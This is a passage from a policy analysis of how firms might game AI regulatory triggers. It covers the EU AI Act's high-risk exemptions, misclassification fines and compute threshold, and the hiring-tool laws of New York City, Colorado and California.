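The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament adopted in June 2026 and which took effect on 27 July, also postponed the duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's research service found in October 2026 that only one of the expected standards, on quality management, had appeared.

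IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU companies were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, and they got a 16-month delay for Annex III. The law that granted the delay also narrowed the trigger for products. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lawmakers made this change openly, but manufacturers could try to avoid the trigger by labelling their AI as one of the excluded uses. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

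The start date also works as a trigger. The high-risk duties will not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its provider significantly changes the design. One sale before the start date is enough to bring the whole product line under this exemption. If the provider of the CV scorer sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

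Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid large redesigns. They could also split a redesign into a series of small updates, none of them significant alone. But language models improve quickly, so a CV scorer that keeps its 2027 model may soon be worse than its competitors. The effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat replacing the underlying model as a significant change.

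### Penalties for misclassification

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU law, can examine a provider's classification and order the provider to comply. If they find that it misclassified the system to get around the high-risk rules, they can also fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million.

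These limits give small providers a much stronger incentive than large ones to misclassify their systems. Suppose compliance costs €200,000, and a provider that gets caught has to pay both that and the maximum fine. A company with a turnover of €5 million faces a fine of up to €150,000, so misclassifying saves it money on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 57 percent. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million, and misclassifying saves money only if the chance of getting caught is below about 1 in 300. These figures leave out lost sales and damage to reputation, which could matter more than the fine to a small company with a few large customers.

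The authority also has to show why the provider chose the wrong category. A provider that made an honest mistake can correct it, and faces a fine if it fails to. The reasons it recorded before selling the system may therefore serve as its defence, particularly where the Commission's examples support different classifications, as they do for CV databases.

### How many systems the list covers

In 2023, before the Act became law, the German organisation appliedAI reviewed 106 AI systems from business areas such as human resources, marketing and finance to estimate how many would be high-risk. It judged 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent not, but could not decide about the other 40 percent, so the high-risk share could be as large as 58 percent. The Commission had assumed between 5 and 15 percent when it proposed the Act in 2021.

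The study is now mainly of historical interest because it applied a draft of the Act without the four exemptions in the final version. Those exemptions could move some systems out of the high-risk group, and the 2026 examples should settle some of the unclear cases. The study's sample of business uses may also not resemble the market as a whole. It provides little evidence about gaming, since the people classifying the systems were not selling them. But the results suggest that, under the draft's wording, a provider with something to gain could have argued for the lighter category in up to two cases out of five without contradicting appliedAI's analysts.

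Once the duties apply, the register will make a better study possible. For every hiring tool that a provider has registered as exempt, a researcher could compare the stated purpose with the provider's advertisements and test whether the tool ranks applicants. Finding the providers that never registered would take more work, such as asking a sample of employers which hiring software they use.

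## When software counts as making the decision in New York City, Colorado and California law

In New York City, Colorado and California, whether the law covers a hiring tool depends on how much the software shapes the decision. Coverage can therefore depend on what recruiters do with the tool's output, and outsiders rarely see how they use it. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, adding a human reviewer does not take a hiring tool off the list of high-risk uses.

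### One hiring tool under four wordings

The definitions below come from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its implementing rule; Colorado's 2024 AI act and the bill that replaced it, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026); and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026).

| Law | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
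| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | The employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions |
| Colorado, 2024 | "substantial factor" | The AI output helps to make the decision and is capable of altering the outcome |
| Colorado, 2026 | "materially influence" | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people |
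| California | "substantially replace" | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement |

Suppose a chain of shops hires in all three places and uses software that scores each CV out of 100. The score counts for 30 percent of the decision, work experience for 40 percent and written answers for 30 percent. A trained recruiter reads every application and can overrule the score. The first row of the next table shows where the law covers this use of the tool, and the other rows do so for different uses.

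| Use of the software | New York City | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score counts for 30 percent, less than experience | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The score counts for 50 percent, more than anything else | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The recruiter approves the scores without reading the applications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The software writes a summary of each CV but no score | No | Probably | No | No |

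In Colorado, software counts as making the decision even if a human reviewer weighs its score against other evidence. In New York City, a reviewer changes that only if something other than the score carries at least as much weight. In California, a reviewer takes the tool outside the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

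Colorado's 2024 act covered output capable of altering a decision, while its 2026 act requires the output to affect the decision. An employer might therefore argue that its recruiter would have rejected an applicant anyway. The argument looks weak for software that scores CVs, since the 2026 act lists scoring among the ways to affect an outcome. The state's attorney general may also write rules with examples and presumptions.

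### New York City's bias audit

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using a covered hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8, which is their selection rate of 40 percent divided by the men's 50 percent. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

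The law sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can fail the audit. But federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue. Avoiding the audit can therefore save an employer much more than the auditor's fee. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' response to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost far more.

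The City Council did not define "substantially assist" when it passed the law in 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection supplied the three-part definition in a rule it completed in April 2023. The rule excludes a score worth 30 percent of a decision if any other criterion weighs as much, though most people would probably agree that such a score substantially assists a recruiter.

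The rule also applies only if a computer at least partly chooses the tool's inputs and their weights. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model whose weights a person set by hand falls outside the law, even if those weights are intentionally discriminatory.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, mostly auditors, and analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule. Software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted to delete the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and the department did. The lobbying made the rule easier to game later, though it was not itself gaming.

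An employer can regroup its hiring criteria to change whether a tool is covered. If the tool's score counts for 40 percent of a decision, and experience, references and an interview count for 20 percent each, the tool is covered because its score has the most weight. If the employer merges the other three criteria into a "recruiter's assessment" worth 60 percent, the tool is no longer covered, even though the employer hires exactly as before.

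An employer can also avoid the rule by splitting the score. A tool might produce one score for skills and another for reliability, each worth 30 percent, alongside an interview worth 40 percent. The software then determines 60 percent of the result, but neither score outweighs the interview. The department might reject both arrangements as shams, but it would first have to find out how the employer weighs its criteria. No study has shown that employers use either arrangement.

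### What 391 employers posted

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff.

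These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might use no hiring software, might give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. It might also be using a covered tool illegally. The students found 14 audits among 267 employers. If only 14 of those employers used a covered tool, all of them had posted audits, but if 140 did, only one in ten had.

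The study coined the term "null compliance" for this problem, and the California report on frontier AI later warned about it. A missing notice is equally inconclusive, since employers may send notices by mail or email. Only someone with access to an employer's hiring process could tell lawful self-exclusion from a violation.

The employers' replies suggest that self-exclusion was common. Of the 26 that answered follow-up questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, though the study doesn't report how many of these used hiring software at all. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but, in order to comply, did not use them for jobs in New York City. This is a documented response to the trigger in which the company changed its practice as well as how it described it. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

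There is also some evidence of open non-compliance. Several auditors said clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Employers may be withholding bad results, but the published audits alone cannot prove it.

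In a longer search, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found more audits, with 116 in 44 reports by November 2024. They covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, whereas an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure violations either.

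### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

A regulator could answer some of these questions by inspecting employers, but New York City has relied mainly on complaints. Applicants seldom know how an employer weighs a score, so they have little basis for a complaint. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective.

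DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department.

The 17 potential problems suggest that the city was missing problems even where it had documents to check. They concerned bias audits that companies had posted, so they can't be used to estimate how many other employers had wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. These could help identify such employers, because an inspector who watches a recruiter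 work can see whether the score really is a minor factor.

### How Colorado removed its impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, classed an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about matters such as employment, housing, lending or health care. An organisation using such a system had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyse the risk of discrimination and set out measures against it.

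Organisations with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not have to do the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as its developer intended, and gave consumers any impact assessment that the developer had supplied. A firm of 60 people might have cut its staff to 49 to qualify, as French firms did under labour law, but it would still have lost the exemption if it trained the software on its own hiring records. There is no evidence that Colorado employers changed their headcounts for this reason.

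Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but publicly expressed reservations, and legislators later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Opponents challenged it in court in 2026 and obtained a restraining order. The order was temporary and did not decide whether the act or the assessments it required were valid.

The legislature replaced the act anyway. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the new bill, shows that senators introduced it on 1 May and it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May.

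Colorado's new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require impact assessments and has no exemption for small employers. An employer using a covered tool must tell applicants about it. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then have inaccurate data corrected and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. Colorado describes human review more strictly than California does, but offers it as a remedy after the decision, and it does not affect whether the tool is covered.

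Technology companies and other critics argued that the 2024 act would impose heavy paperwork, especially on small businesses, and discourage AI development in Colorado. Polis also objected that the act regulated a system's discriminatory results regardless of intent. People who share these concerns can argue that notices and a right to review help the affected person directly, and that existing discrimination law still applies. The 2026 act confirms that both the developer and the user of a tool can be liable under that law.

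The best argument for keeping the assessments, instead of relying on explanations after each rejection, is that a rejected applicant sees only one decision. An employer that tests its software across thousands of applications can find a bias that no applicant could detect alone, and can fix it before rejecting more people.

Elected legislators made this change in recorded votes, so it was not gaming by firms. It may reduce later gaming, because an employer has less to gain from avoiding a notice than from avoiding an annual assessment. Some incentive remains because the act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for administrative processing. A vendor could replace the score in its CV tool with a written summary that steers the recruiter just as well. A summary that said "strong candidate" would probably count as a recommendation, but a subtler one might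 not.

A company that makes a component is exempt if someone builds it into a covered tool without the company's actual knowledge. This protects suppliers from liability for uses they could not have foreseen, but it also gives them a reason not to ask customers what they are building. The state has planned for little enforcement. The act provides $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work will need less than half of one full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give companies 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

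### Which businesses and activities California covers

California kept its risk assessments but narrowed one of the main triggers for them. The rules apply only to a "business" under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which means a for-profit company that does business in the state and meets at least one of three tests:

- its annual gross revenue exceeds $26.625 million, a figure that the state adjusts for inflation
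- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households a year
- it earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing consumers' personal information

The second test doesn't count information that a company only collects. A recruitment firm with revenue of $20 million could score 150,000 applicants a year and remain exempt, as long as it didn't buy, sell or share enough data to meet either of the last two tests. "Sharing" here means passing data on for targeted advertising.

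The law's aggregation rule for corporate groups is fairly narrow. A company below the thresholds is covered if it controls or is controlled by a covered business, uses the same branding and receives consumers' personal information from it. A group could therefore keep its hiring operation outside the law by putting it in a small subsidiary with a different brand, although the parent would still be responsible for its own use of the results.

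A covered business needs a risk assessment for any of six activities, which Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) describes as high-risk:

- selling personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising
- processing sensitive personal information, with exceptions for some routine staff administration
- using ADMT for a significant decision, such as one about hiring, housing or lending
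- using automated processing to infer traits such as ability or behaviour from systematic observation of applicants, students or workers
- using automated processing to infer such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or food pantry
- processing personal information that the business intends to use to train certain technologies, including ADMT for significant decisions and facial recognition

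A human reviewer affects only the ADMT trigger. If the chain of shops filmed applicants throughout a trial shift and used software to infer their ability, it would need an assessment even if a manager made every hiring decision. But if the software only scores CVs, a human reviewer may be enough to avoid an assessment.

### From "facilitate" to "replace"

In its first formal draft, in November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency defined automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to include software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that a person uses its output as a key factor. This would have covered a CV score that counted for half of a hiring decision, even if the recruiter making the decision was careful. In May 2025 the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace" and defined "substantially replace" as deciding without human involvement.

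The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency wanted to focus on riskier uses, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere. The agency left open that it might revisit the definition. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) notes that the change followed broad criticism of the earlier draft. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, and dropped a separate trigger for profiling people for behavioural advertising.

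The regulator narrowed its own rule, but the effect on hiring could be large. In 2024 Groves and colleagues knew of no hiring system on the market that fully replaced human judgement. If employers keep recruiters properly involved, the ADMT trigger will cover few CV scorers.

One commenter feared that another change, removing references to artificial intelligence, would let companies claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The California Privacy Protection Agency disagreed, because the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisions. Spreadsheets and databases are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making, so companies also cannot avoid the rules by relabeling their software as one of these.

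### The timetable and the reviewer's time

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. A business must now complete an assessment before it starts any of the six activities, but has until 31 December 2027 to assess those it began before 2026 and is continuing. Separate duties for ADMT, such as notices and a right to opt out in some cases, apply from 1 January 2027. Businesses must send the agency their first reports, on assessments from 2026 and 2027, by 1 April 2028.

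Those reports will state how many assessments a business did for each activity and include a certification under penalty of perjury. The agency dropped a plan to collect shortened versions of the assessments, but it can require a business to submit a full report within 30 days. A business that considers its recruiters sufficiently involved has no ADMT assessment to report. Unless the agency investigates, it may be unable to tell whether that exclusion is correct, just as the Cornell students could not tell in New York.

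The cost of real human involvement rises with the number of decisions. If a proper review takes five minutes and a recruiter costs $36 an hour, reviewing each application costs $3. If assessing the software and meeting the related duties would cost $30,000 a year, human review is cheaper for an employer with fewer than 10,000 applications a year. A small employer can then avoid the assessment by having recruiters properly review applications, which also makes the software less risky.

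For an employer with 60,000 applications, proper review would cost $180,000, six times as much as complying. If recruiters instead spent ten seconds on each application and clicked "approve", review would cost $6,000. That would not meet California's definition of human involvement, though the employer's written policy might look the same. An investigator could look for this practice by checking how long recruiters spend on each application, what they open besides the score and how often they depart from the score.

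## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold for general-purpose models

Besides its Annex III list of uses, the EU AI Act has a trigger that a developer can meet before anyone has used its product. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, poses a "systemic risk" if the developer trains it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk.

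### The presumption and how to rebut it

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a stand-in for these capabilities and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

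In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run, because they have to reserve computing capacity in advance anyway. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, since later training can raise it above the threshold.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, for example by submitting actual or forecast benchmark results showing that its model will be well behind the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether already in place or planned, as grounds for rebuttal. European data protection regulators took the same view of safeguards in their nine-criteria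 test.

Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the standard rises as those models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that was among the best in 2024 could be ordinary by 2027, and a provider training a similar one then would have a good case for rebuttal. This partly compensates for the fixed compute threshold, but the Commission has to decide each case separately.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A developer that keeps its training compute to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore less sure of avoiding the rules than a solar developer with a 49.9 MW farm. The criteria for designation, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

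*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a model that generates proteins and took about 10^24 FLOP to train. But under the Act, only a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Generating proteins does not meet this test, though the Commission allows exceptions. A specialised biological model could therefore be dangerous and still fall outside both the presumption and the power to designate.

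The Commission first proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smallest models it had used as examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which the law was not meant to cover.

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks for as long as the model exists, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Open-source developers also lose an exemption from some of the Act's documentation requirements for general-purpose models. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models,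 block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Calculating a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about as long as a short word. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it, for a total of about six.

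Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10 percent below the threshold. If the provider uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for further training, equivalent to 2.5 trillion more tokens, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. For comparison, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

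A provider can instead estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 47 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a provider can't lower its total by training at lower precision, as it could if the Act used the processing score from the American export rules.

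The Commission accepts compute estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate. This tolerance is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but it gives a provider close to the threshold a reason to choose assumptions that lower its estimate. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so it could at least check whether the assumptions all push the estimate down.

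### What the Commission adds together

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and one of its recitals names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and synthetic data is training material that another model has written. Suppose that the extra 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the example consisted of fine-tuning and synthetic data. The provider's full accounts might look like this:

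| Activity | FLOP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Generating 1 trillion tokens of private training text with a 400-billion-parameter model, and keeping the best tenth | 8 × 10^23 | Yes, all of it |
| Safety tests | 1 × 10^23 | No |
| Experiments that taught the engineers a better method | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| Training the 400-billion-parameter model | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
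| **Counted total** | **1.05 × 10^25** | |

The discarded text puts the total over the threshold, since counting only the tenth that the provider kept would give about 9.8 × 10^24, just under it. The Commission counts all of the text because the provider could not have found the best tenth without generating the rest. But a provider may leave out a failed data-generation experiment if it discards all the results, so whether a discarded batch counts can depend on what the provider calls it.

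Synthetic data that anyone can access is also exempt, because a provider often can't distinguish it from other text on the internet. If the provider in the example published its training text, its total would fall to 9.7 × 10^24. Few companies would give valuable data to their competitors just to avoid a notification, so this exception probably does little harm.

The guidelines deal well with the most obvious kind of splitting. A provider might train a model to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, call the result version 1, and treat later training as a separate version 2 that used only 1.5 × 10^24. The Commission treats everything the provider, or someone acting for it, does to the model after the main training run starts as part of the same model. A provider that merges several models or starts from an existing one must also include the compute that went into those models. This rule has no time limit, unlike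 Ireland's old rule for forestry, which looked back only three years.

### When another company modifies the model

The rule changes when an unrelated company does the further training. Companies often adapt existing models, and the Commission did not want to make each of them a provider. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

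If the original provider of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP adds another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, it must notify the Commission. An unrelated customer who adds the same amount normally does not become a provider, because the addition is less than one-third of the original compute (3 × 10^24 FLOP), so nobody has to notify. In the extreme case, a second company could add almost a third to the compute of a model that started just below 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP without meeting the presumption.

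If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, and the original is not a systemic-risk model, the limit drops to a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, this limit is 90 times stricter, so the customer would become a provider after all. If the original does pose systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, and a company that exceeds it takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

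The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. It admits that few modifications are currently that large. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) arrived at a much lower figure in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Using published data on how models improve with compute, they calculated that about 14.4 percent more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2 percent, the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from noise. They rounded this up and proposed counting fine-tuning towards an American threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. The customer's modification, at nearly 17 percent, would count by that standard.

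Neither percentage can cover every important modification. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of pre-training compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent. A limit low enough to include such cases would also apply to a vast number of small developers. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

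### Why lawmakers chose compute

A provider can estimate compute before training starts, which leaves time to plan safety tests and security. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The calculation is simple enough that two engineers with the same records should get similar answers, whereas they could disagree much more about whether a test result indicates danger.

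The threshold also exempts most small companies without a separate revenue test. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training with 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million, which implies roughly $10 million at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Almost no company would spend that much on a single training run unintentionally.

Supporters generally see compute as a first filter, after which tests can show which models are dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it this way, drawing on work by Heim and Leonie Koessler. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests should not be the main trigger, because no set of tests can cover every risk from an advanced system. With a compute trigger, a model trained with enormous compute would still get attention even if nobody had thought to test for its dangerous ability.

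Compute figures come from the provider, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking them under any of the regimes it compared. The Commission can now demand information and fine a provider that fails to notify, but it first needs some reason to suspect a model. A provider that stays below the threshold has no duty to report its training compute.

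### How the line drifts in two directions

The link between compute and capability has weakened since lawmakers agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2023. At the rate given in the first section, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 16 in three years. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown even faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts its doubling time at about six months, which is a factor of about 64 over three years.

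These trends call for opposite corrections. The threshold now covers many models that are far behind the most advanced ones, and raising it would fix that. But it is already too high relative to any fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because developers can reach that level with less and less compute.

The Act's definition measures a model's capabilities against those of the most advanced models. This suits a law meant to regulate a few leading companies, but it is less suited to preventing disasters, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after someone else builds a more capable one.

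*Beyond Training* argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. It points to models that use more computation on each answer, software that lets a model use tools and keep a memory, and compression that fits strong models onto ordinary computers. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist it cites, similarly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor always in the same direction. These are good arguments against relying on compute alone but weaker ones against using it as a first filter, since a developer that uses ten times as much training compute usually gets a better model.

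### Distillation, expansion and longer answers

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for ordinary engineering techniques that save training compute without making a model less capable. Developers use all of them for good commercial reasons, so using them doesn't show that anyone is avoiding the law. The table compares three of their estimates and proposals with the Commission's later guidelines.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed fix for the EU | 2025 guidelines |
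|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from an earlier model | Up to about 90 percent | Cover the new model if the earlier one was above the line, or use a line of 10^24 FLOP | Leave out the training of the earlier model |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20 to 76 percent | Use a line of 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | Count both stages, but make no allowance for the saving |
| Spending more compute on each answer | About 99 percent, for 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer | Convert the extra compute into training compute and add it | Leave it out |

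The best-known way of learning from an earlier model is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces material to train a smaller "student". The teacher in the example above was the 400-billion-parameter model. Training it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the student's counted total, but the guidelines don't include that compute in the student's total. If the student had been pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, its total would have been 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and its provider would not have had to notify the Commission.

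There is a case for the Commission's choice, because one teacher can train dozens of students, and counting its full compute toward each would cover small models that are nowhere near the frontier. The first fix that Pistillo and Villalobos propose has this problem, since it would cover even a tiny student of a large teacher. Their second fix depends on the 90 percent estimate, which comes partly from comparing model sizes. In one experiment they cite, the best students used 60 percent less compute to match ordinary models, which would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^24 instead of 10^24. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings.

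The gap is narrower if the Act covers the teacher. A developer might never sell its largest model and use it only to train the ones it sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Training a student for sale could arguably be such a process. The developer would then have to assess the teacher's risks, and the results should reveal a good deal about the student.

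Expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model, which learns faster than one trained from scratch because some of its parameters are already trained. A developer might expand a model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and then use another 5 × 10^24 to train the larger version, for a total of 7 × 10^24 under the guidelines. If expansion saved half the compute, the result would be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would fall below the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

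The compute a model uses to answer questions is the hardest kind to fit into the Act. A model can use more of it by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and picking the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can replace about 99 percent of training compute, and that it can replace even more in mathematics and coding. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer would be roughly equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

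That proposal would give up the trigger's main advantage, which is that the provider knows the training compute in advance. Customers may decide how long the model works on a problem, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that expensive answers limit how widely a company can offer such a model. The cost is less of an obstacle for someone who needs only a few very good answers, which may be true of the most dangerous users. The Commission's power to designate models is probably a better remedy than a more complicated formula, because the Commission can consider what a model does when given plenty of time.

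### How many models are above the line

During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. Using Epoch AI's data, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 such models at the end of that year, with none known to be above 10^26 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold.

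Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They built scenarios for developers' total compute use and its division among models, then counted the models above each threshold. Epoch AI projected that about 10 "notable" models, such as those that set records or have many users, would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

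Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was then only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a threshold would keep the Commission's workload steady, but providers could no longer be sure in advance whether a model would be covered, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold before they finished training. It would also release models from scrutiny merely because developers had trained larger ones.

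### Pressure to raise the line

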